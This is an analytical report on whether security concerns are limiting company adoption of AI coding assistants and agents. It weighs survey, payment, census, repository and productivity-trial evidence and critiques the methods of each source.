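In 2025 respondents rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust with a neutral option in the middle. Some 33 percent chose one of the two trusting answers and 46 percent one of the two distrusting ones. In 2026 "accuracy" was gone from the question, and respondents chose the circumstances in which they trusted the output:

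| When respondents trust AI output, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 87 percent combines every answer except "not for most work tasks" and "not sure". A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily have said in 2026 that they trusted it when they could check its output, without changing their mind. Twenty-three percent of developers surveyed trust AI for many tasks, and 7 percent would also rely on it for important decisions.

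Stack Overflow's starting figure of 31 percent is also doubtful, because the 2025 results show 33 percent of respondents trusting AI. Stack Overflow may have used the wrong number, since Tech Brew (2025) gives 31 percent as the share who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024.

The same surveys offer a better comparison, because Stack Overflow asked in both years how favourably people viewed AI tools, with similar answer options. Favourable views rose from 60 to 62 percent and unfavourable ones from 20 to about 22 percent. Attitudes seem to have barely changed while use kept growing.

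### How worried is worried?

Security companies have sponsored most of the surveys about security concerns with AI coding tools. For Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*, the research firm UserEvidence surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026. Of these, 97 percent used coding assistants, but 64 percent were moderately or extremely concerned that the assistants would introduce security defects. Only 30 percent described their organisation's use as fully governed, meaning that the organisation formally approved, centrally managed and actively monitored the tools.

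More than half of the people surveyed were executives or senior leaders, and 13 percent were technical contributors such as developers and architects, so "engineers" is a loose description of the sample. Everyone worked for an organisation with at least 500 employees, and 78 percent were in technology or online software. The sample would have included few hospitals or defence contractors that don't allow the tools, so the 97 percent figure is probably too high for companies in general.

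The often-repeated figure that nine in ten security leaders have concerns comes from Salt Security's *AI Coding Assistants and the New Security Challenge* (2026). The polling company Censuswide surveyed 100 security leaders in the UK and the US over four days in May 2026. With so few respondents, the 90 percent figure has a margin of error of about six points either way. More importantly, it includes anyone who named at least one risk. The most common, insecure coding patterns, was named by 29 percent. Black Duck's survey used a similarly loose count to reach 90 percent, which included everyone who was at least somewhat concerned. Only 25 percent were extremely concerned.

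GitLab's *Organizations Are Generating AI Code Faster Than They Can Control It* (June 2026) reports a larger survey, in which The Harris Poll questioned 1,528 developers and technology buyers in six countries. Four in five agreed that their organisation had adopted AI tools faster than it had written policies for them. Yet 91 percent said their organisation actively used two or more AI coding tools, and 54 percent said three or more. Ninety-one percent were likely to respond by investing in governance tools within a year.

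Black Duck sells tools for finding flaws in software, and GitLab sells a platform for managing how companies build it. IT Security Guru's *Nine in Ten Security Leaders Concerned About AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) announced Salt's survey together with the launch of Salt's new governance tool. A company that sells controls for AI-written code benefits most when its customers use a lot of AI and worry about it, and gains nothing if they give it up. Salt concludes that adoption is too widespread for organisations to reverse course, which may well be true, but Salt would have a reason to publish that conclusion even if it were false.

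Self-reports can be unreliable even when nobody has anything to sell. In GitLab's survey, 87 percent of respondents were confident that their team could find out within 24 hours whether AI-generated code had contributed to a failure in a live system. But among organisations that had an incident in the past year, 34 percent had been unable to tell whether AI-generated code contributed to it.

### Which Copilot did companies delay?

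CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66 percent of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Microsoft Copilot because of security concerns. Microsoft Copilot is a different product from GitHub Copilot. If the survey had covered GitHub Copilot, it would be the best available evidence that such concerns were holding back coding tools.

Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant that answers questions and drafts text using a company's emails and documents, is a different product from GitHub Copilot, the coding tool. CoreView surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, the office software. They feared that Microsoft Copilot would expose confidential files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026)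 describes similar worries about access permissions and about sharing links that reach outsiders. Neither account mentions code. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which lists the two Copilots separately, 68 percent of the people who answered the question about ready-made AI tools used GitHub's and 31 percent used Microsoft's.

The survey is still a relevant comparison because it suggests that security concerns can hold up an AI product that searches data a company has never properly secured. A coding agent with access to internal documents could meet the same objection. But CoreView combined delays with cancellations, so it is unclear how many of the 66 percent were pauses. CoreView also sells software for cleaning up SharePoint permissions.

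### Governance and gains in Black Duck's survey

Black Duck's survey found that 90 percent of respondents with fully governed AI use reported a major improvement in productivity and release speed, compared with 44 percent of other respondents. The press release for the survey, *AI Coding Hits 97% Enterprise Adoption* (2026), calls governance "the ROI [return on investment] multiplier". Mascellino (2026), in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, also wrote that the lack of governance was limiting productivity. If they are right, security concerns could raise adoption, because companies that respond with good controls would get more out of the tools and expand their use.

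But the survey took place only once, and the gains could have led to the governance rather than the other way around. A company whose developers become much faster with AI has good reason to buy more licences, which someone then has to manage, and it can also afford monitoring. A company with disappointing results may leave a few enthusiasts to carry on without any formal policy.

Respondents' rank might also contribute to the gap. Among top executives, 74 percent reported a major improvement, compared with 38 percent of technical contributors. Executives may also be more inclined to call their company fully governed, having approved the policy themselves. But rank can't explain the whole gap of 46 points. If only rank mattered, the gap would be just 36 points even if every governed respondent were a top executive and every other respondent a technical contributor.

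Respondents' impressions of their own company could account for some of the rest. A manager who thinks the AI programme is going well is likely to rate both its controls and its results highly. The governance rating is clearly imprecise, since 17 percent of the "fully governed" respondents relied on developers to note by hand which code came from AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure productivity before and after companies introduce controls, ideally with some teams getting them later than others. Until then, Black Duck's result is compatible with governance helping a lot or not at all. The result does make it hard to argue that governance usually ruins the benefits, because respondents at the companies with the most controls were also the most satisfied.

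### Why worried people keep using the tools

The survey results differ partly because the surveys questioned different people. Salt surveyed security leaders, who are responsible for breaches, and JetBrains surveyed developers, who have deadlines. Priorities differ even within a company. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at one technology company and found that everyone valued correct code most. Beyond that, sales staff valued security most, while researchers cared more about adapting the assistant to specialised code. These findings are little more than anecdotal, because the respondents were spread over several divisions.

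In Black Duck's survey, however, the users and the concerned respondents can't be separate groups. Since 97 percent use the tools and 64 percent are at least moderately concerned, at least 61 percent must use the tools despite being concerned.

Many respondents can probably report being "extremely concerned" without giving up their assistant. None of these surveys made people choose between less risk and the time assistants save, which Black Duck's respondents estimated at eight hours a week per developer. Stack Overflow's figures suggest that when people do have to choose, many use the tools despite their concerns. In 2025, 81 percent of its respondents agreed that they had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using agents, and by the following April the share using agents had nearly doubled.

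Using AI coding tools can also raise concern about them. In Black Duck's survey, 51 percent of the extremely concerned respondents used assistants for more than half of their new development, compared with about 38 percent of everyone else. People who handle more AI-written code may see more of its flaws, in which case rising concern would be a by-product of rising adoption. But 44 percent of the extremely concerned called the quality of the code excellent, compared with 27 percent of the whole sample, which is odd if they had seen more flaws. Black Duck suggests that they review the code more carefully. Some respondents may also choose the strongest answer to every question.

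People who use AI less often are more likely to doubt its accuracy. In an early 2026 poll for Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 percent of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38 percent of daily users. The question was about learning, and frequent use may itself lead people to trust AI. Still, if concerns are limiting how much developers rely on AI, these polls suggest the concerns are more about accuracy than about a breach.

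### Bans, and the question about quitting

Survey questions about restrictions are more useful than questions about worry, because a ban directly limits what people can do. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28 percent agreed that their company's IT or security staff had strict rules against their using agents. This is the clearest survey evidence that security policy is limiting adoption, although some of those people would not have used agents anyway.

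If the same share of developers had still been under such rules in mid-2026 and had obeyed them, agent use could not have exceeded 72 percent, but JetBrains found 90 percent. Either many companies had lifted their bans, or many developers were ignoring them, or the two surveys sampled very different people and defined "agent" differently. Repeating Stack Overflow's question in the same words would help narrow down these explanations.

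Estimates of how many companies ban coding assistants also vary. *AI‑Coding Becomes a Risky Norm*, a 2025 report by the security company Checkmarx, found that 20 percent of organisations forbid them, based on a survey of more than 1,500 security managers and developers. In a survey the following March by Black Duck, also a security company, only 1 or 2 percent of respondents gave a company ban as their reason for not using assistants. Black Duck's respondents came overwhelmingly from technology companies, so the lower figure is not evidence that bans had fallen sharply. Checkmarx surveyed 2,350 people for its next edition, *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI*, but the public summary has no new figure for bans.

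Questions about bans do not measure how many people have stopped using AI coding tools. To find out, pollsters would have to ask everyone who used one at work a year ago whether they still do and, if not, why they stopped. The possible answers should distinguish withdrawal by the company for security reasons from cost, poor results and a change of job. People who only switched products would count as current users. Pollsters should also ask managers what they have withdrawn, because a company can keep a tool but cut its permissions.

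None of these organisations appears to ask about losing access to AI tools. DORA's 2025 questionnaire, *Survey Questions*, asks to what extent people feel that using AI at work is mandatory, and a question about losing access would fit well beside it. Academic researchers have not filled the gap either. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 surveys of AI coding assistants, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They found mostly short-term studies of productivity or single tasks, and called for more research that follows users over time and examines governance.

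A survey would have to ask many people the question, in the same words every year. If 5 percent of users gave up the tools in a year, and a quarter of those did so for security reasons, about 190 people in a sample of 15,000 users would report it. In a sample of 100, the size of Salt's, about one person would.

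## What payments, usage records and code repositories show

Payment and usage records don't depend on who answers a survey, and some appear monthly or even weekly. But most cover all AI products, not only coding tools, and they rarely show why a company cut or stopped its spending.

### What the Ramp AI Index counts

Ramp sells corporate cards and software for paying bills, so it can see what its customers buy. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. Ramp identifies these payments from merchants' names and the items on receipts and bills. By this measure, 55.9 percent of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), gives 56.8 percent for October.

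This is a very loose measure of how widely companies use AI. A company of 5,000 people counts as an adopter if it pays for a single cheap subscription, which could be for drafting marketing emails. The index covers AI in general because one bill from Anthropic or OpenAI can include programming, customer service and office work. In November, however, Ramp began to divide spending by department. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending it could classify. Some of that probably paid for models that the teams build into their own products, but Ramp's spending figures are still a much better guide to coding tools than its adoption figures.

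The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, points out that it also misses AI features built into other software. The index could therefore leave out a company that gets a coding tool as part of a larger software contract.

The index also shows only the net change. It rises by one point whether 3 percent of businesses start paying in a month and 2 percent stop, or 1 percent start and none stop. JPMorganChase's research on small businesses separates adopters, which have paid for AI at some time, from users, which are paying now. The gap between those two numbers comes closer to measuring dropout.

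### Slower growth in spending, and Ramp's reasons for it

Ramp's customers spent 1.65 percent more on AI in October than in September. At that pace, spending would grow about 22 percent in a year. Kharazian sees this as a warning for AI companies, because investors had assumed much faster growth.

According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. In October these heaviest spenders paid a median of about $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 at the median company that pays for AI. Total business spending would fall by 8 percent if the top 1 percent cut their spending by a tenth, and by 10 percent if a security scare halved spending by all the others. A flat total could therefore mean that a few hundred companies had trimmed their budgets or that thousands had stopped using AI. Most of the top companies are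 venture-funded firms in technology, finance and technical services, so a shortage of funding could hit many of them at once.

Kharazian lists four risks to growth: the concentration of spending, its slow spread to other sectors, falling prices, and weak spending by engineering teams. Those teams' spending has fallen from its summer peak, although their use is still rising. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), published two months earlier, attributed lower spending to price cuts, summer holidays and a shift to cheaper models. Some companies had told Ramp they were making a cheaper model the default for all staff because it performed well enough.

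Security appears in neither list, but this is only weak evidence that it isn't a cause, because Ramp's payment records look the same whether a company cuts back over security or over cost. Comparing sectors is a slightly better check. If security were the main thing slowing adoption, growth should be weakest in finance and healthcare, which handle the most sensitive data. Between August and September, the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.2 percentage points in healthcare, but by 0.6 points in finance, the same as in manufacturing. It fell only in the information sector, which includes software companies and was already at 80 percent. Changes this small over one month could easily be noise.

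Ramp's data also suggest that people still start most of the work. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that token use falls sharply at weekends. Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock, each day's share would be closer to a seventh, or 14 percent.

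Security rules may contribute to this pattern, because an agent that needs a person's approval for each command stops when everyone goes home. But the same pattern would appear if agents finished their tasks within working hours, or if companies had extended AI to more staff with ordinary office schedules. Sunday use may also have grown even though its share fell, and it did if total token use grew by more than about 56 percent over the period.

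### Why spending misleads when prices move

Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so changes in spending can understate or overstate growth in use. If spending rises 5 percent while the price per token falls 30 percent, use has grown by 50 percent, because 1.05 / 0.70 = 1.5. If spending rises 5 percent while the price rises 20 percent, use has fallen by 12.5 percent.

According to Ramp, customers that track their token costs through it spent 8.9 percent more on tokens in the week ending October 23 than in the same week a month earlier, but used 37.1 percent more of them, so the average price fell by about 21 percent (1.089 / 1.371 = 0.794). Ramp cautions that these customers are not representative of all its AI spending. Fortune (2026) reports from Ramp's data that the price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. A company whose monthly bill stayed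 the same could have been using 69 percent more tokens by then.

The average price can also fall without any supplier cutting its prices. Suppose an advanced model costs $2 per million tokens and a simpler one costs 50 cents. A company that divides its tokens evenly between them pays an average of $1.25. If it then uses the advanced model for only 30 percent of its tokens, the average drops 24 percent, to 95 cents. To someone who sees only the bill, the company may look as if it is using less AI, even if it is using just as many tokens.

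Falling prices could therefore explain why engineering teams are spending less than they did in the summer while using more. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of how much developers rely on AI. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by token use because some were running throwaway tasks to raise their rank. If a company ends such a contest, its token use falls even though its developers rely on AI as much as before.

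### Company size in the Census Bureau's survey

The government's figures are far lower than Ramp's. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent had done so in the period ending May 3, 2026. The share was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees, 32 percent among those with 100 to 249, and under 20 percent among those with four or fewer. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts a later wave, ending August 9, and describes use as roughly one-fifth among the smallest firms and more than one-third among the largest. Those descriptions are too rough to show whether use changed over the summer.

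The overall figure is low partly because most firms are tiny. TechInformed reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9 percent of American firms but have 56.2 percent of the employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the Census survey, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is probably more relevant to coding tools, since large companies employ many developers, while small businesses such as corner shops don't employ any.

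Company size explains little of the gap between Ramp's figures and the Census Bureau's, though. Half of the small businesses in Ramp's index pay for AI, a higher share than the Census Bureau finds among firms with 250 or more employees. Ramp's customers are unusual at every size, and Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that businesses choosing Ramp are more likely to adopt AI. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) also describes its customers as more "tech-forward" than typical businesses.

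*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds a third figure, from a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich, an investor in AI companies, warns against averaging the three figures or treating them as a trend, because they describe different populations.

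A change in the Census questionnaire makes it hard to follow the trend before late 2025. Until that November, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about use in any business function. The Federal Reserve's (2026) growth figures for the old question imply a level of just under 10 percent, but the new question produced about 18 percent by the end of the year. The change in wording probably caused most of that jump.

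Between December 2025 and May 2026, when the survey's wording stayed the same, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. If security departments were capping the use of AI in general, one would expect the opposite, because small firms seldom have a security department. A supplement to the survey asks businesses that don't use AI why not, which could eventually provide more direct evidence.

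### The plateau that ended in July 2025

In June, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that Ramp's index had levelled off at 41 percent in May after ten months of growth. She suggested that companies might be frustrated by poor returns. Ramp then reported a half-point fall for June, which seemed to confirm her report.

Adoption rose again the next month, to 43.3 percent, according to Kharazian's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025). Ramp had also improved its method for recognising AI purchases, which made June's measured fall smaller. The index fell again in September, and Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) described the decline as unusually broad, with adoption flat or down in almost every industry. A month later, Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported a new high. By the following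 spring, half of the businesses were paying for AI, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying for AI | Reading at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 41% | Levelling off |
| June 2025 | 41.3% | Down 0.5 points, later revised to 0.1 |
| July 2025 | 43.3% | Rebound |
| August 2025 | About 44.5% | Growth |
| September 2025 | 43.8% | Second fall of the year |
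| October 2025 | 44.8% | Growth |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | Above half for the first time |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | Growth, but slower than a year earlier in some months |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | Growth |

The Census survey showed similarly misleading declines. Under the old question, its figure fell from 9.3 to 8.4 percent in July 2025, the month Ramp's figure rebounded, and Gizmodo reported a decline among firms with more than 250 employees.

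Treating every fall in Ramp's index as a plateau would have produced two false alarms in 2025. From May to October, the index never went more than one month without reaching a new high. Requiring six months without a new high would have avoided both false alarms, but it would also take half a year to detect a real plateau.

The 2026 figures are also provisional. Ramp reported in September that spending per employee among the top 1 percent had fallen 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, and Fortune repeated the claim. Ramp's later table puts the August figure at $8,568, above the July figure in the September report. Ramp may have raised its July figure again too, so it is unclear whether spending fell.

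Revisions can also exaggerate growth. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes a change in method to capture more of what large companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's current table still implies 43.8 percent for September 2025, the figure it published at the time, so some of the rise since then could come from better counting.

### What revenue and seat numbers can add

Suppliers know how many customers they have and how much each one uses, but they publish these numbers selectively. A company selling shares has to disclose more. Anthropic apparently reported in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale that price cuts took about $600 million off revenue growth. The figure comes from SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, so it is best treated as rough. If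 it is about right, Anthropic's revenue growth understates the growth in how much its customers use.

Even exact revenue figures for one supplier would reflect customers switching between suppliers as well as changes in overall adoption. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the share of Ramp's business customers that paid OpenAI fell from 35.8 to 35.2 percent. Over the same months, the share paying Anthropic more than doubled, from 14.3 to 30.6 percent, and the share paying for any AI rose by 5.6 percentage points. Someone who had only OpenAI's customer numbers would have seen a plateau. By October 2026, Anthropic was ahead, with 44.8 percent to OpenAI's 40.6 percent, which fits the rise of Claude Code in JetBrains' surveys.

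Paid seats for GitHub Copilot would be a more direct measure of company adoption, since Copilot is solely a coding tool. Axios reports only that millions of developers use it, which does not distinguish paying companies from individuals or free users. Seat numbers have also become harder to interpret because GitHub has moved Copilot to usage-based billing. A company paying a fixed fee could keep seats for developers who never opened the tool, but heavy users can quickly become expensive when billing depends on usage, and some companies have responded with spending caps. A fall in seats or in use per seat after such a change could therefore reflect cost rather than security concerns.

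In Ramp's data, barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribed at the end of the year, but in 2024 more than 80 percent were. An annual loss of just under 20 percent would be close to the higher-dropout case in the Bass model, where use settled at about three-quarters of potential users. But the 2024 figure predates the mass-market agents and covers every kind of AI product. The average contract also grew from $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025. Kharazian wrote in 2025 that a fall in retention or contract size would make him reconsider his view that business spending on AI would keep growing.

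### Traces of agents in public code

Coding agents leave traces in public projects, mainly instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and signatures on commits (saved sets of changes to a project). In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that 22.2 to 28.7 percent had used coding agents by February 21, 2026.

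The lower estimate of 22.2 percent counts only projects with visible traces of agents. The researchers found agent files in 12.1 percent of the projects and signed commits or similar traces in 11.5 percent of the rest. The higher estimate allows for agents that leave no signature. In a rerun that April, only about 65 percent of the projects with agent files also had commits that the researchers could attribute to an agent. If the same share holds for projects that use agents but have no agent files, the search missed about a third of them, so the researchers divided the number they had found by 0.65.

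They have published several rounds of estimates. The April figures come from *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), which also examined 12,794 projects created after August 2025.

| Date | Projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | Established | 15% | 19% |
| February 2026 | Established | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| April 2026 | Established | 26.5% | 32.9% |
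| April 2026 | Created after August 2025 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The new projects also use agents more heavily. Among projects with agent files, agents had helped with more than a fifth of the commits in 42 percent of the new projects and 20 percent of the established ones.

These are some of the best figures on coding agents specifically, but they may not reflect how companies use them. All the projects are public, which excludes code such as a bank's payment system, and the new ones had at least 10 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so their developers are enthusiasts. Java and C#, two established languages, are less common among the new projects than among the older ones.

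The method is also much better at detecting growth than a reversal. The researchers count commits made at any time since January 2025, so a project that used an agent once and then banned it still counts as an adopter. They would have to count only recent commits to find a reversal, and even that count could mislead, because developers can switch off the signatures or keep the instruction files out of the shared project. A company worried about revealing its methods might do either while increasing its use of agents.

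Code repositories also record whether agents' work is accepted. Agents often submit changes as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before merging it into the project. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study in which 83.8 percent of pull requests made with Claude Code were eventually merged. If reviewers began to reject many more of these pull requests, less of the agents' code could reach the finished product even if developers used agents as often as before.

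### Cyberhaven's workplace records

Cyberhaven, a data security company, monitors how data moves on its customers' computers. Its records include private code and the use of free tools, which the Ramp and GitHub data do not cover. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) draws on records of hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies. The share of developers at these companies using coding assistants rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2025 to 49.5 percent by December. These figures include some agents, because Cyberhaven counts Claude Code and Cursor as coding assistants. The share of developers using two or more assistants doubled from 16 percent in January to 32 percent in November.

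Over the same year, growth in the use of ordinary AI chat tools began to level off. A study that counted only chatbots might have reported a plateau in workplace AI just as the use of coding tools was starting to grow rapidly.

Cyberhaven sells software that finds AI tools in use at a company and controls what data employees give them, so it benefits if AI use looks widespread and dangerous. Its claim that 39.7 percent of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data deserves particular caution, because each customer decides what to label sensitive. The count of developers depends less on judgment. Cyberhaven's customers care enough about data leaks to pay for monitoring, so if security concerns held back coding tools anywhere, they should have done so at these companies, but use there more than doubled. However, the monitoring itself may have made these companies willing to allow the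 tools, in which case companies without it might be more restrictive.

A ban can be hard to detect because 58.2 percent of Claude use at these companies went through personal accounts. If a company cancelled its Claude contract and its employees kept using Claude through their own accounts, Ramp's data would show a lost customer, but Cyberhaven's might show almost no change.

### Signals of a plateau or a reversal

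The table gives the latest reading for each signal and explains how to interpret a change in it. Any of these changes could have causes other than security, so the evidence for security would usually be a comparison or a detail about timing.

| Signal | Latest reading | Plateau or reversal | Innocent explanations | What would point to security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adopters | 56.8% of Ramp's businesses pay for AI, October 2026, up 1 point | No new high for six months; a lasting fall | Most likely buyers already pay; Ramp changes its method | Growth stops in sectors with sensitive data but continues in similar sectors without it |
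| Dropout | Under 20% of subscribing companies, 2024 (Ramp) | A higher rate for several quarters | A move to another supplier; cost; business closures | Former users name security and have not replaced the tool |
| Active seats | 49.5% of developers at Cyberhaven's customers, December 2025 | Fewer active users among the same number of developers | Substitution; job changes | Companies disable accounts soon after an incident or risk review |
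| Tokens per developer | No direct figure; total tokens up 37.1% in a month, October 2026 (Ramp) | A lasting fall on similar work | More efficient tools; spending caps; fewer throwaway tasks | Use falls where rules tightened but not where only budgets did |
| Renewals | Average AI contract of $530,000, 2025 (Ramp) | Smaller or fewer renewals after adjusting for price | Price cuts; removal of idle licences | Customers cite a failed risk review or exclude agents from the new contract |
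| Permissions | None from Ramp, the Census Bureau or Cyberhaven | More companies withdraw access than extend it | Staged introduction; staff changing roles | Agents lose the command line or web access, but code suggestions stay |
| Share of merged code | 83.8% of Claude Code pull requests merged in one study | Agents' share of merged changes falls | Hidden signatures; harder tasks; more human work | Reviewers reject agents' changes over security flaws |

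The order in which the signals change could also help identify the cause. A company worried about an agent can cut its permissions the same day but may have to wait months for its contract to expire, so permissions and tokens per developer would probably fall first and renewals last. A company that only wants a smaller bill has little reason to change permissions and would be more likely to choose a cheaper model, cap spending or cancel idle seats. Permissions are therefore the most useful signal for distinguishing security concerns from cost-cutting, but Ramp, the Census Bureau and Cyberhaven provide no figures on them.

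## Why companies adopt: productivity experiments and other pressures

A company that restricts AI coding tools because of a security concern loses whatever benefit they provided. The more work the tools save, the more serious the concern may need to be before the company restricts them. Researchers have been measuring these savings since 2022, and their results range from a large gain to a loss. Companies also adopt the tools for reasons other than measured savings.

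### The first experiments

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. According to *Vibe Coding*, the 55.8 percent result became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature, although it came from 95 people doing one two-hour exercise.

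Trials on ordinary work gave a smaller and much less certain figure. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide how widely to use Copilot. Microsoft and Accenture gave a random group of developers access months before the others. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order over about six weeks. Many developers ignored the offer, so the researchers estimated the effect on those who took up Copilot because of it. They measured output in pull requests. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

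| Company | Trial | Developers | Change in pull requests | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 – April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July – December 2023 | 320 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | September – October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 analysed | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined result is clearly above zero, but it fits a gain of 6 percent about as well as a gain of 46 percent. Developers' output varies so much from week to week that even a trial with thousands of people gives an imprecise estimate. A second Accenture trial was disrupted when the company laid off 42 percent of the participants, and including the remaining data lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code after developers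 adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17 percent.

In the first two weeks of Microsoft's trial, only 8.5 percent of the developers with access to Copilot signed up. By the following April, developers in the control group were asking for it, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

### METR's two trials

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got a very different result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The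 developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

Earlier trials had mostly given people an unfamiliar task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), for example, 96 Google engineers worked on a single assignment, and Becker and colleagues put the speedup at 21 percent. METR's participants knew their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, far better than a language model could. Only 44 percent had previously used Cursor, the trial's main tool. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the slowdown to other developers or later tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed is harder to dismiss. If people can believe they are a fifth faster while working more slowly, survey figures such as the eight hours a week in Black Duck's poll are weak evidence of a real saving.

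METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18 percent for the ten who had taken part in the earlier study, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and by 4 percent for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that a coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

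The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some developers who would have accepted the restriction for more money. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

The recruiting problem would be worse inside a company. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) rejects a randomised trial of Copilot as a whole because taking it away from engineers who already rely on it would measure the harm of losing it rather than the benefit of having it. For a company considering a ban, though, that harm is the more useful number. It could easily exceed the original benefit, at least for the first few months, because developers have reorganised their work around the tool. Some would also switch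 to another AI tool, perhaps without permission.

### Coding agents at Microsoft

The most informative company study of agents so far is not randomised. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the command-line version of Copilot. They predicted how much early adopters would have produced without an agent, based on the output of colleagues who used neither. The adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests than predicted (interval 14.5 to 33.7 percent). Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for years, so this gain is in addition to any from the older tools.

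People who choose to start early may differ from those who don't. The researchers checked for this by treating October 2025 as the rollout date, and found no gain then. They also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50 percent more when they used one on five or more. They may have used agents most in weeks when the work suited agents, so 50 percent is probably too high an estimate of the agents' effect.

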